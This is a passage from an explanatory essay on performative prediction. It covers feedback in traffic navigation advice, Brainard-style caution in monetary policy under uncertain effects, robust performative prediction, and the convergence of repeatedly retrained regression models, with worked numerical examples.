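1. The centre starts with a gap of 5 minutes. In the simulation all of A's drivers switch, and B becomes slower by 15 minutes.
2. The centre tries a forecast in which B is slower by 15 minutes. Now all of B's drivers switch to A, which becomes slower by 25.
3. The centre tries 25 minutes. All of A's drivers switch to B, which is again slower by 15, and the search goes back and forth between these two results forever.

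The search overshoots because each minute of error in the forecast produces four minutes of error in the opposite direction (g = 4). *Damping* means moving only a fraction w of the way from the old forecast to the new result. Each round then multiplies the distance from the correct forecast by 1 − w(1 + g), as long as the switching share stays below 100%. The distance shrinks if w is less than 2/(1 + g), which is 0.4 here. Without damping, w is 1, so the search settles only if g is below 1. On these roads, that means fewer than a quarter of the drivers have the app. Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar condition for models that an analyst retrains repeatedly.

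The table shows the forecast gap after each round, with a minus sign where B is the slower road.

| Round | No damping | One tenth of the way each time | Successive averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −15 | 3 | −5 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | −15 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The last column uses the *method of successive averages*, which moves half of the way in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. The operator doesn't have to know g, because the steps eventually become small enough for any value. It lands exactly on 1 in round 4 only by coincidence. Small steps also make the method slow. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) works through a small network in which the average traveller's excess over the quickest route falls from 23.6 to 3.07 in two rounds. In the next round a different route becomes the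 quickest for one group, and the textbook says the method takes a very long time to converge even on this small network. *Multi-class within-day dynamic traffic equilibrium with strategic travel time information* (2024) uses a faster variant, which adjusts the step to the distance between the current solution and the new result. In its model, some drivers see current travel times and others see forecasts.

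The correct forecast on the two roads is cautious because of how drivers react, not because the search is damped. It is one minute whatever value of w the operator picks. If the operator skipped the search and published each round's figure, drivers would receive every wrong forecast before the correct one.

### Advising only some of the drivers

The search depends on drivers responding to the size of the gap. Many navigation users take whichever route is at the top of the screen, so shrinking the announced gap from 5 minutes to 1 doesn't change which drivers switch. Their response jumps when a different route moves to the top, as the nurses' did when they visited only patients above a set forecast. If more than a quarter of the drivers on each road use the app, the jump is large enough that no announcement comes true.

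The operator can instead send only some of A's drivers to B. Sending a quarter of them makes travel times on the two roads equal, and sending an eighth gives the lowest average time. Kaysi preferred to send everyone to the quickest route where that worked, but recommended spreading drivers over several routes when the search did not settle. Because giving different advice to drivers who ask at the same moment might be politically or legally unacceptable, Kaysi suggested alternating the advice over time so that each route gets its share. Where the advice appears on roadside signs, the operator can also leave the signs blank and let drivers divide as they normally would.

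When average travel time is at its lowest, fairness is also a practical problem. The drivers the app sent to B finish 2.5 minutes sooner than those it left on A, and anyone on A who found this out would want to switch. If enough of them did, the saving would disappear.

### Simulations from the early 1990s

Kaysi tested these remedies in a simulated morning rush hour. Drivers chose between two parallel routes, each with two bottlenecks, and could not change route on the way. Other traffic joined both routes halfway. About once in each five-hour simulation, an accident halved the capacity of one stretch of road, typically for 25 minutes. Kaysi varied the share of guided drivers up to 100% and simulated 200 days for each setting.

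In the basic version, the centre updated its advice every 2.5 minutes and always recommended the quickest route. Average delay fell the most when 20% or 30% of drivers followed the advice, but only by 4.6%, or a little over a minute from an average of 27.5 minutes. That result assumed perfect knowledge of how many cars would arrive. Guidance was better than no guidance until about 70% of drivers were guided. At high shares, the advice was right for as few as half of the guided drivers, no better than choosing between the two routes at random.

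With half of the drivers guided, advice based on forecasts cut the average delay by 0.81 minutes, only 0.18 minutes more than advice based on current queues. The simulation probably understates this difference, because drivers reached the first bottleneck instantly and the queues had no time to change before they arrived. Forecasts did more to prevent very long delays. The longest delay for guided drivers fell by 26% when a tenth of drivers followed the advice and by 18% when all did.

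Kaysi then changed how the centre gave advice. In one of the changes, the centre recommended a route only if it was at least a minute quicker, and otherwise spread the drivers across routes. This lowered average delay when a large share of drivers were guided, and the advice was right more often at every share. The rule is conservative because it treats a small predicted gap as no gap, but it also spreads traffic, and the simulation does not separate the two effects. In the best combination, the centre knew future demand, checked its advice against the drivers' likely response, and updated it every 30 seconds so that few drivers got the same message. Average delay then hardly rose even when everyone followed the advice, which was right more than 95% of the time.

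Kaysi distinguished two ways in which information can make traffic worse. *Overreaction* occurs when the operator or the drivers fail to foresee how many others will respond, so congestion moves from one road to another. *Concentration* occurs because better-informed drivers agree more closely on which route is best, and it can happen even if they all predict correctly. Better forecasts can prevent overreaction but not concentration, because in concentration each driver is already making the best choice available.

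De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned the assumption that guidance always reduces congestion. In their model, commuters choose when to leave and which of two routes to take, and the capacity of each route varies at random. Telling every driver the exact capacities lowers the expected cost of travel. But Kaysi cites earlier theoretical work by Arnott and colleagues in which perfect information can leave drivers worse off on average than no information. Information can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the benefit of avoiding a blocked road outweighs the congestion caused when many drivers make the same choices.

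How readily drivers switch routes also matters. *System performance and user response under real-time information* (Mahmassani and Jayakrishnan, 1991) simulated a congested commuting corridor, modelling the traffic and drivers' responses to in-car information as separate components. Kaysi cites a related study by Mahmassani and Chen, which found that traffic improved very little when drivers switched for any gain, however small, instead of waiting for a worthwhile one. Drivers who ignore small differences damp the feedback, much as the one-minute rule does.

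Kaysi describes a simulation in which the benefits did not peak early. Total travel time fell by 2.5% when a tenth of vehicles had guidance and by 6.2% when all did, and unguided vehicles also benefited. In an early Tokyo trial, drivers of the few equipped cars saved 9% to 14% of their travel time, although one commentator observed that this kind of guidance tends to work less well as more cars have it. A trial system in Berlin predicted travel times with a crude rule, and a survey found that commuters rarely followed its advice because they had come to believe they could do better.

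### Navigation services in three Italian cities

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes for trips from GPS records from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. For each service, they raised adoption from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and measured carbon dioxide emissions and *route diversity*, the number of road segments that at least one car used.

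At full adoption, cars used 12% to 14% fewer road segments in Florence, 4% to 7% fewer in Milan and 10% to 14% fewer in Rome than with no adoption. In light traffic, full adoption rarely increased emissions. It cut them by 2% to 5% in Florence and by 7% to 11% in Milan, while in Rome the change ranged from a 3.7% cut to a 2.4% increase.

In heavy traffic the cities differed more. Emissions in Florence were lowest at 70% to 80% adoption. In Milan, emissions with Google Maps and the TomTom services kept falling until full adoption, when they were down 19% to 22%. Bing Maps and Mapbox cut emissions most at 60% to 70% adoption, by about 12%. In Rome the best adoption rates were lower, and the average cut at those rates was only 3.3%. At higher adoption, four of the six services raised emissions above their level with no adoption.

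| Service in Rome, heavy traffic | Adoption with the lowest emissions | Increase over no adoption, past a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Maps | 20% | 9.1% |
| Mapbox | 40% | 4.6% |
| Google Maps | 40% | 2.2% |
| TomTom Fastest | 40% | 0.5% |
| TomTom Shortest | 60% | none |
| TomTom Eco-routing | 70% | none |

Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differ because of where the services sent traffic. In Milan, the services sent it to major roads that had been lightly used, and in Rome to roads that were already busy. The researchers tested this kind of effect on an artificial grid of streets. When all cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling even as the cars converged on fewer streets. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, emissions levelled off. Sending many cars down a few roads is therefore harmful mainly when those roads or their junctions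 lack spare capacity.

These results reflect concentration but not overreaction, because the routes were based on typical traffic conditions and did not change as the simulated roads filled up. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that a live feedback loop would make the effects worse, but it could also make them milder, since an app with live data can direct drivers away from a road that has become slow. The size of the benefit depends on how badly drivers choose without an app. In the main simulations, unguided drivers misjudged the time on each stretch of road by a random factor between one and five, though the patterns were similar with smaller and larger errors.

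*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) reports that, in a simulation of Salt Lake City, Google Maps guidance reduced travel time by 6.5% and emissions by 1.7% for the drivers who used it. The paper compares traffic with and without guidance for one group of vehicles during the Covid-19 pandemic, when traffic was light, and predicts larger benefits in heavier congestion. The results from Rome suggest that this prediction may be wrong when most drivers use the same service.

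### Better forecasts, varied advice or tolls

The evidence supports varied advice more than it supports cautious forecasts. In Kaysi's simulation, looking ahead made little difference to average delay, and the changes that prevented harm at high adoption worked largely by keeping drivers from acting on the same message at once. Forecasts would also do little about the convergence that Cornacchia and colleagues found, because it arose without any overreaction. An operator whose users respond to the size of a predicted delay should still announce the travel time that will hold after they react, and damped updating is a sensible way to find it.

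Competing apps are unlikely to provide the variety. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes different services recommend for the same trip overlap by 76% on average, and that mixing services gave similar results to using one. They also argue that offering up to three alternative routes helps only marginally. But they did not simulate a service that deliberately spreads its users across a city, so the case for doing this relies on Kaysi's much smaller network.

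Drivers may also learn to allow for one another. *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, a laboratory experiment, found that giving everyone information was counterproductive in the short run. After participants adjusted, informing some or all of them led to better outcomes than informing nobody. An operator who judged a new service by its first weeks could conclude too early that fewer people should have it.

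Tolls would deal with concentration directly, by charging drivers for the delay they cause others. At the best split on the two roads, 437.5 cars are on A and 562.5 on B. One more car slows every other car on its road by a fiftieth of a minute, for a total delay of 8.75 minutes on A or 11.25 on B. A driver who moves from A to B adds a net 2.5 minutes to the other drivers' total travel time. If B carries a toll that drivers value at 2.5 minutes, they will settle at the best split by themselves, and the app can give all of them the same accurate travel times. But the toll would have to appear when the accident happens and go away when the road clears, and it would save only nine seconds per driver. Neither Kaysi nor Cornacchia and colleagues simulated a toll, so their results don't show whether the savings on a real network would be large enough to justify one.

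## A policymaker who does not know how strongly an action will work

A traffic operator who wants to announce the delay that will remain after drivers react has to know how many will react. Similarly, the forecaster in the trading example needs a value for g to calculate the best factor, 1/(1 + g). The forecaster can't estimate g from records made before anyone used the forecast, so at first has only a guess and some idea of how wrong it could be. Since the 1960s, economists have studied a similar problem, in which a government or central bank knows which way its action will push the economy but not how hard.

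### Brainard's problem

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, asked how an authority should act when it is unsure how the economy will respond. The authority sets an instrument u, such as an interest rate, and the outcome is

y = au + e.

The multiplier a is how far y moves for each unit of u, and e is everything else that affects y. The authority wants y as close as possible to a target y*.

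If the authority knows a, and e averages zero, the best choice is u = y*/a, as if e were sure to be zero. The authority cannot change how much e varies, so moving u away from this value would only add a further miss. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*. *Monetary policy and uncertainty* (Batini, Martin and Salmon, 1999), a Bank of England article that works through Brainard's argument, credits the result to Theil.

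Now suppose that a is uncertain too, with mean ā and variance σ², and independent of e. The expected squared miss becomes

(āu − y*)² + σ²u² + Var(e).

The first term is the squared bias, which disappears at the full dose, u = y*/ā. The second is variance that the authority creates by acting. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = āy*/(ā² + σ²),

which is the full dose divided by 1 + σ²/ā². Some shrinking pays however small σ² is. Close to the full dose, a slightly smaller u adds almost no bias, but it reduces the variance straight away.

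For example, suppose a central bank wants to bring inflation down by 2 percentage points, and a one-point rise in interest rates lowers inflation by either 0.5 or 1.5 points, with equal probability. The average effect is 1 point, so the full dose is a rise of 2 points. The variance is 0.25, and the formula gives 2/1.25, or 1.6 points.

| Rate rise | Fall in inflation if the effect is weak | Fall if it is strong | Average squared miss |
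|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |

With a rise of 1.6, the bank falls 0.4 points short on average. It accepts this because the full dose would overshoot by one point if the economy responded strongly. A rise of only 1.2 would be as bad as the full dose.

Batini and colleagues apply the rule to an economy where inflation carries over from one period to the next. The cautious bank leaves part of the excess in place and has to act again in the next period. Economists call spreading the response over time in this way *gradualism*. Inflation then takes longer to return to its target. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England study, explains that a bank may still prefer this because trying to get back to the target at once makes a very large miss more likely.

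### The best shrinkage factor when g is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know g has Brainard's problem in a different form. Neither Brainard nor Schmitt works out this case, so what follows is a new derivation that combines the two. In Schmitt's model, the error of the forecast cH in use is (c(1 + g) − 1)H − noise. The factor c therefore takes the place of the instrument u, 1 + g takes the place of the multiplier, and the target is 1. If g has mean μ and variance s², and is independent of H and the noise, the expected excess in deployment risk is

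(c(1 + μ) − 1)² + c²s².

It is smallest at

c = (1 + μ)/((1 + μ)² + s²).

Suppose the forecaster does not know whether the outcome will move against the forecast or with it, so μ = 0, and suppose s = 0.5. The best factor is then 1/1.25, or 0.8, the same proportion of the full dose that the central bank chose. This factor reduces the expected excess from 0.25 to 0.20, but increases the error on past data by (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

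Shrinking does not always help. If g is either 0.5 or −0.5, the unshrunk forecast has an excess of 0.25 either way. The factor of 0.8 reduces this to 0.04 if the outcome moves against the forecast, but raises it to 0.36 if the outcome moves with it. Shrinking still helps on average because the reduction of 0.21 is larger than the increase of 0.11.

The next table keeps s at 0.5 and varies the average feedback.

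| Average feedback μ | Best factor if g were certain to equal μ | Best factor with s = 0.5 | Expected excess at c = 1 | Expected excess at the best factor | Cost on past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.28 |

At μ = −0.5, the outcome tends to follow the forecast, and a forecaster who was certain of this would double the signal. The uncertainty fully offsets the doubling, so the best factor is 1. If s is above 0.5, the best factor is below 1 for every value of μ, so a forecaster this uncertain about the feedback should shrink the signal even when they expect the forecast to be self-fulfilling.

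When μ is well above zero, most of the benefit comes from correcting for the average feedback. At μ = 0.5, a forecaster who ignored the uncertainty would choose a factor of 0.67 and have an expected excess of 0.11, only slightly worse than the 0.10 at the best factor. Estimating the average feedback is then more useful than working out how uncertain the estimate is.

### Planning for the worst case

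The formula needs a mean and a variance, and a forecaster may not trust any guess at either. Suppose the forecaster knows only that g lies between g₁ and g₂, with g₁ no lower than −1, and wants the worst possible excess to be as small as it can be. The worst case is always at one end of the range. Raising c makes the error at g₂ worse and lowering it makes the error at g₁ worse, so the best factor makes the two equal:

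c(1 + g₂) − 1 = 1 − c(1 + g₁), which gives c = 2/(2 + g₁ + g₂).

This rule, also a new derivation from Schmitt's model, puts the midpoint of the range into the formula for a known g. If g lies between 0 and 2, the factor is 0.5, and the worst-case excess falls from 4 to 0.25. The width of the range does not affect the factor. For any symmetric range narrower than ±1, the midpoint is zero, so the rule produces no shrinking.

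Planning for the worst case is less cautious here than minimising the average loss, because it shrinks the forecast less. If every value of g between 0 and 2 is equally likely, a factor of 0.46 minimises the average loss, while a factor of 0.5 minimises the worst-case loss. If g is either 0.5 or −0.5, a factor of 0.8 gives a lower average loss than not shrinking, but it raises the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.36. A forecaster who cares only about the worst case would therefore not shrink the forecast.

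The worst-case rule is also fragile. If the range extends below −1, the outcome may run ahead of the forecast, and any use of the signal could produce a larger error than ignoring it, so the best factor becomes zero. A forecaster who puts g within ±0.99 should therefore use the whole signal, while one who puts it within ±1.01 should always predict the baseline. The evidence is unlikely to be good enough to distinguish those two ranges.

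The two approaches can respond to the same news in opposite ways. In the inflation example, a bank following the worst-case rule raises rates by the full 2 points, which misses by one point whether the effect is weak or strong. Suppose the bank learns that the weak effect might be only 0.1 instead of 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, it now raises rates by 2.5 points, to limit the damage if policy hardly works. Under the rule that minimises the average, it reduces the rise from 1.6 points to 1.4, because the effect has become more uncertain. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a research paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports that Onatski and Stock, who looked for rules that work well in the worst case, also found that the possibility of policy having almost no effect calls for stronger action.

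### When a decision changes the probabilities

In the basic form of *stochastic programming*, a branch of stochastic optimisation, a decision affects how good or bad each outcome is, but not how likely it is. This form does not cover problems with decision-dependent uncertainty, such as that of the shopkeeper whose price affects demand.

Brainard's problem doesn't fit it either, because the spread of outcomes depends on the action. In the inflation case, the outcome has a standard deviation of 1 point after a rate rise of 2 points, 0.8 after a rise of 1.6 points, and zero after no rise. An analyst who treated the spread as fixed would choose the full 2-point rise.

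A decision can also change what the decision-maker learns. Drilling a test well reveals earlier how much oil a field contains, without changing the amount. A forecaster's choice of c changes the outcome and also affects how precisely g can be estimated from later records. In Schmitt's model, with the rest of the relationship known, the standard error of an estimate of g from n observations is σ/(c√n), where σ is here the standard deviation of the noise. A forecaster with c = 0.5 therefore needs four times as many observations as one with c = 1 to estimate g equally precisely. The formulas above cover a single period and leave this effect out. A forecaster who plans to revise the forecast later has some reason to start a little bolder than those formulas imply.

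These problems are harder to solve than ordinary ones. When the probabilities are fixed and every outcome's cost curve is bowl-shaped, the expected cost is bowl-shaped too, so a computer can find the best decision by always moving downhill. But if the decision also shifts the probabilities, the expected cost can have several low points, and a downhill search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. The search also requires a description of how each decision shifts the probabilities, which is called the distribution map in performative prediction.

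In *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, Xue and Sun (2024) assume that the analyst has such a map but that it is partly wrong. They call it the *nominal* map and consider every map that, for each model θ, gives a data distribution within a distance ρ of the nominal one. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when a small sample from one distribution is enough to show that the other is wrong. A model's *robust risk* is its worst deployment risk under any of these maps, and Xue and Sun look for the model with the lowest robust risk.

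If the set contains the true map, every model's true deployment risk is at most its robust risk, so the analyst has a ceiling on the loss before deploying anything. Xue and Sun also show that the chosen model's risk exceeds that of the truly optimal model by at most about √(ρV), where V is the variance of the optimal model's loss under the nominal map. For this limit to hold, the set only has to cover the true distribution that the chosen model produces. The corresponding limit for an analyst who trusts the nominal map depends on the map's largest error for any model, including models nobody would deploy. Xue and Sun acknowledge that either limit may be loose, so comparing them only suggests that the robust choice has an advantage.

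In one simple case, the method shrinks the model's parameter toward zero. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is θ times a random quantity z. Under the nominal map, z has a mean of 1 + θ and a variance of 1, so the deployment risk is θ + θ², which is lowest at θ = −0.5. Guarding against other maps adds a penalty of √(2ρ) times the size of θ. With ρ = 0.125, the penalty is half the size of θ, and the best choice moves to −0.25, halfway to zero.

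However, robustness in this sense does not always mean caution. Xue and Sun don't apply their method to Schmitt's model, but doing so leaves the best factor at 1/(1 + g) for every value of ρ, where g is the analyst's nominal value. The same factor minimises both the ordinary and the robust risk because the forecast error is normally distributed around zero and both risks increase with its variance.

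The reason is that the set allows the same distance ρ for every model, but a mistake about g does less damage to a timid forecast than to a bold one. If the analyst's value for g is off by Δ, the distance between the resulting distribution and the true one is c²Δ²/(2σ²), which is zero when c is zero. An analyst who is mainly worried about a wrong g should therefore use the formulas for g directly, or let ρ grow with the boldness of the forecast.

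Xue and Sun ran three experiments with simulated reactions. In the first, a model used real credit records to predict which borrowers would default, and applicants changed three of their nine features to get a better score. The analyst assumed one strength of reaction, while the true strength varied around it. As ρ increased, the robust model's loss varied less across the possible strengths. The method could improve the worst case more when the true strength could be further from the assumed one.

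In the second experiment, the analyst had observed how people change two of the features and wrongly assumed that they never change the other seven. Xue and Sun used a shortcut that gives large losses extra weight, which is equivalent to choosing some value of ρ. The shortcut did better than the ordinary optimum in the worst case when the error was moderate or large, but worse when the assumed map was correct.

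The third used artificial data on a majority and a minority that reacted differently. Giving large losses more weight narrowed the gap between the two groups' losses but raised the population's overall loss.

An analyst who sets ρ too high gets an overcautious model. Xue and Sun suggest either listing the maps to protect against and choosing the smallest ρ that covers them, or tuning ρ on a small sample from the setting where the model will be used. Both methods require some knowledge of how people might react.

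Other papers use different sets of distributions and have different aims. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) addresses the gap between a sample and the distribution it came from, measuring distance by how far the data would have to move. Its procedures retrain a model repeatedly until it reaches a robust version of a stable point, and the paper bounds how far that point can be from the performative optimum. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) describes the performative framework as more general than ordinary robust methods, which usually need specific assumptions about the set of distributions. It also describes the assumptions behind one earlier combination of the two as unrealistic.

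### When uncertainty calls for a stronger action

Brainard's result requires a and e to be independent. Batini and colleagues point out that he himself noted exceptions when they are not. If their covariance is κ, the best action becomes

u = (āy* − κ)/(ā² + σ²),

and a sufficiently negative κ raises it to the full dose or beyond.

In the inflation example, suppose that without any rate rise, inflation would fall by 1 point whenever policy is weak and rise by 1 point whenever policy is strong. The uncertainty about the policy then cancels the uncertainty about everything else. The full rate rise of 2 points lowers inflation by exactly 2 points in both cases (1 + 1 and 3 − 1), and a smaller rise would lower it by too little in both. If inflation would move by 1.5 points on its own instead of 1, the best rate rise is 2.2 points, which is more than the bank would choose if it were certain of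 the effect.

The same exception applies to forecasts. If the strength of the signal is also uncertain, with an average of 1, the numerator of the formula for c also includes the covariance between that strength and g. With μ = 0 and s = 0.5, the best factor exceeds 1 when this covariance is above 0.25. This could happen if investors crowd most heavily into the signals that work best, since a strong signal would then partly offset the strong feedback.

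Another exception arises when a central bank is unsure how long inflation persists. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, showed that the bank may then do best to respond more aggressively, although uncertainty about other parts of the economy still calls for a weaker response. Pinkwart (2010), in *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation*, sets out the model behind this result. Next year's inflation depends on this year's inflation and output, and interest rates affect output with a delay. The bank wants to keep both inflation and output close to their targets.

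A simplified example shows why the answer changes. Inflation is 2 points too high. The bank can remove u points now, with an output loss of λu². Next year's excess is the remaining 2 − u points multiplied by an uncertain persistence with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The expected squared excess is then 1.25(2 − u)², compared with (2 − u)² if persistence were known to be 1. With λ = 1, the best u rises from 1 to 1.11. The bank does more because the unknown number multiplies the remaining excess, so a larger action reduces the uncertainty. A smaller action reduces it in Brainard's problem, where the unknown number multiplies the action itself.

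Söderström's result holds only if the bank cares about output. In the simple version, a bank that doesn't (λ = 0) removes all 2 points whether or not it is certain about persistence. Söderström also found certainty equivalence in this case. But Craine found in 1979 that uncertainty about persistence led to tighter policy even with a single target.

Pinkwart traces the disagreement to the order of two modelling steps. Söderström measures inflation as a deviation from its target and then assumes that persistence is independent of the shocks to inflation. If one assumes independence first and subtracts the target afterwards, persistence and the shocks become correlated, with a covariance equal to the target times the variance of persistence. The uncertain persistence then multiplies the whole inflation rate, not only its deviation from the target. This makes lower inflation more predictable,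 so the bank sets a higher interest rate even when inflation is on target.

Pinkwart applies this to a 2010 proposal by Blanchard and colleagues to raise inflation targets from 2% to 4%. The higher target would increase the covariance, so uncertainty would strengthen the case of central bank committee members who want higher rates. Lowering a target would have the opposite effect.

For a forecaster, the equivalent question is whether the unknown number multiplies the forecast or the problem that a conservative forecast leaves unsolved. On the hospital ward, nurses make fewer visits when the forecast understates a patient's risk. If the hospital doesn't know how fast an unvisited patient's condition worsens, and severe decline is disproportionately harmful, that uncertainty is a reason to raise the forecast when the aim is to reduce harm. Uncertainty about how the nurses respond is still a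 reason to lower it when the aim is accuracy.

### What central banks have done with the principle

Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, coined economists' term for this principle, "Brainard conservatism". In work by Sack, cited by Batini and colleagues, an optimal rule that ignored uncertainty about the economy's parameters reacted to shocks more strongly than the Federal Reserve had in the previous couple of decades. Allowing for that uncertainty made the rule somewhat more cautious. This is consistent with policymakers having followed Brainard's reasoning, but they could have moved slowly for other reasons.

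One such reason is poor data. Statistical offices revise their output figures, and nobody can directly measure the *output gap*, the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustainably produce. Batini and colleagues report studies by Smets and by Rudebusch in which large measurement errors made the best response to reported inflation and output markedly weaker. This caution is closer to shrinking a noisy estimate than to Brainard's argument, because better data would remove the need for it even if the effect of interest rates remained as uncertain as before.

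In *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, Williams (2013), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, returned to uncertainty about the effects of policy. He used a simple model of the economy to derive optimal policies under that uncertainty and applied them to the Federal Reserve's situation at the time, when it was keeping short-term rates near zero and buying bonds on a large scale.

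Pinkwart cites a 2008 statement by Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, that the cautious response is not always appropriate. This exception became more pressing when inflation surged after the pandemic. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Brandao Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) estimated a model of the euro area and derived an interest rate path that guards against inflation lasting longer than expected. On this path, the central bank raises rates earlier than it would if it fully understood how shocks to wages, profits and prices feed through to inflation. They describe the modest downside of acting early as insurance against a long period of inflation away from target, whereas in Brainard's problem the bank insures itself by doing less.

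Batini and colleagues conclude that uncertain parameters and poor measurements probably favour a weaker response, while doubt about the whole model could favour a stronger one. They also point out a problem with calculating either response from past data. In a separate paper, Martin and Salmon estimated how the British economy responded to interest rates between 1980 and 1997 and used the results to find the best rule for setting them. If the Bank of England adopted that rule, people might change their behaviour, and the estimated responses, along with the variances used to decide how cautious to be, might no longer hold.

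## A regression model retrained on data it has changed

When people's responses make a model's estimates out of date, an analyst usually collects new data and refits the model. But people respond to the refitted model too, so the new estimates may also go out of date. Perdomo and colleagues call this cycle *repeated risk minimisation*. In each round, the analyst deploys a model, records the outcomes, and replaces the model with the one that would have had the lowest loss on those outcomes.

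The trading model shows how the cycle can succeed or fail. In use, the outcome is Y = H − gcH + noise. An analyst who has deployed the factor c and regresses the new outcomes on the signal H finds a slope of 1 − gc, so retraining gives

c(next) = 1 − gc.

A refit leaves only the factor 1/(1 + g) unchanged, and this factor also has the least error in use. When g is positive, each round of retraining overshoots this factor and multiplies the distance from it by g, as in the traffic centre's undamped search. Retraining then settles only if g is below 1.

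The next table shows a new example with g = 1.5, where the best factor is 0.4. In this example, the analyst has enough data in each round to measure the slope exactly.

| Round | Latest data only | Latest data, ridge penalty λ = 1 | All data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.69 | 0.375 |
| 3 | −1.63 | −0.02 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 0.51 | 0.395 |
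| Settles at | never | 0.286 | 0.4 |
| Excess deployment risk there | – | 0.08 | 0 |

Using only the latest data, the analyst finds in round 1 that outcomes moved against the signal, and so reverses the forecasts. The reversed forecasts then push outcomes the other way, and the next refit gives a factor of 1.75. By round 4 the excess deployment risk is 58. An analyst who kept the original model would have had an excess of 2.25.

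The third column adds a *ridge penalty*, a charge of λc² on top of the squared error, which makes large coefficients costly. Retraining then gives

c(next) = (1 − gc)/(1 + λ),

and each round multiplies the distance from the settling point by g/(1 + λ), or 0.75 here. The model settles at 1/(1 + λ + g), which is 0.286. This is below the optimum because the penalty keeps pulling the factor down after the swings have died away, but the excess loss of 0.08 is small next to 2.25.

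Retraining would converge with any penalty above g − 1, which is 0.5 here. A penalty of 0.6 would lead to a better factor, 0.32, but each round would remove only about 6% of the remaining distance to it. With a penalty of 3, the model would settle quickly at 0.18, where the excess is 0.30.

In the last column the analyst refits on every batch so far, including the one from before deployment. If the batches are the same size, this amounts to the method of successive averages used for traffic forecasts, and retraining reaches 0.4 without any penalty. Pooling is the better remedy here, but it relies on the world changing only in response to the model. If the signal itself weakens over the years, old batches will mislead the analyst.

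### Why a penalty makes retraining converge

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence, which combines three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much the data change with the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other.
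- *Smoothness*, β, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves.
- *Strong convexity*, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point as the parameters vary.

Suppose the analyst replaces one model with another at distance d. The data shift by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most βε/γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

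A ridge penalty adds λ to the curvature γ. The penalty does not depend on the data, so ε and β do not change, and the ratio becomes εβ/(γ + λ). In the trading example, the ratio is g/(1 + λ).

If the loss has no curvature, retraining can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is yθ, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. If y is positive, refitting sets θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next refit sets θ to 1. The model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even if ε is tiny. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)θ² changes the next value of θ to −εθ/λ, so θ shrinks toward 0 if λ is greater than ε.

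Kehrenberg and colleagues stress that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the three assumptions fails, though it may still happen. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit model on 18,357 real records while applicants adjusted three of their ten features to look safer. The bank used a ridge penalty to give the loss enough curvature. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly but kept changing when they responded strongly. The researchers also tried moving the model one small step towards the new fit in each round. It again settled when applicants responded weakly, although even the weakest response they tried was too strong for the convergence guarantee they had proved for this method.

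The condition is easier to meet if part of the data doesn't respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the ratio is then scaled down to the share of the data that does respond. If 40% of the data in the trading example came from a market without followers, the multiplier would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and retraining would converge. But the stable model may change from round to round if outside events change the unresponsive part.

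### When the outcome runs ahead of the forecast

Sensitivity measures the size of a response but not its direction, so the condition is the same for g = 1.5 and g = −1.5. Damping, however, can work only for g = 1.5. In each round, it multiplies the distance from the stable factor by 1 − w(1 + g), where w is the step size. This shrinks the distance for g = 1.5 if the steps are small enough, but for g = −1.5 the multiplier is 1 + 0.5w, so the distance grows at every step size. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves more generally that once εβ/γ reaches 1, there are problems on which the small-step method doesn't converge for any choice of step sizes.

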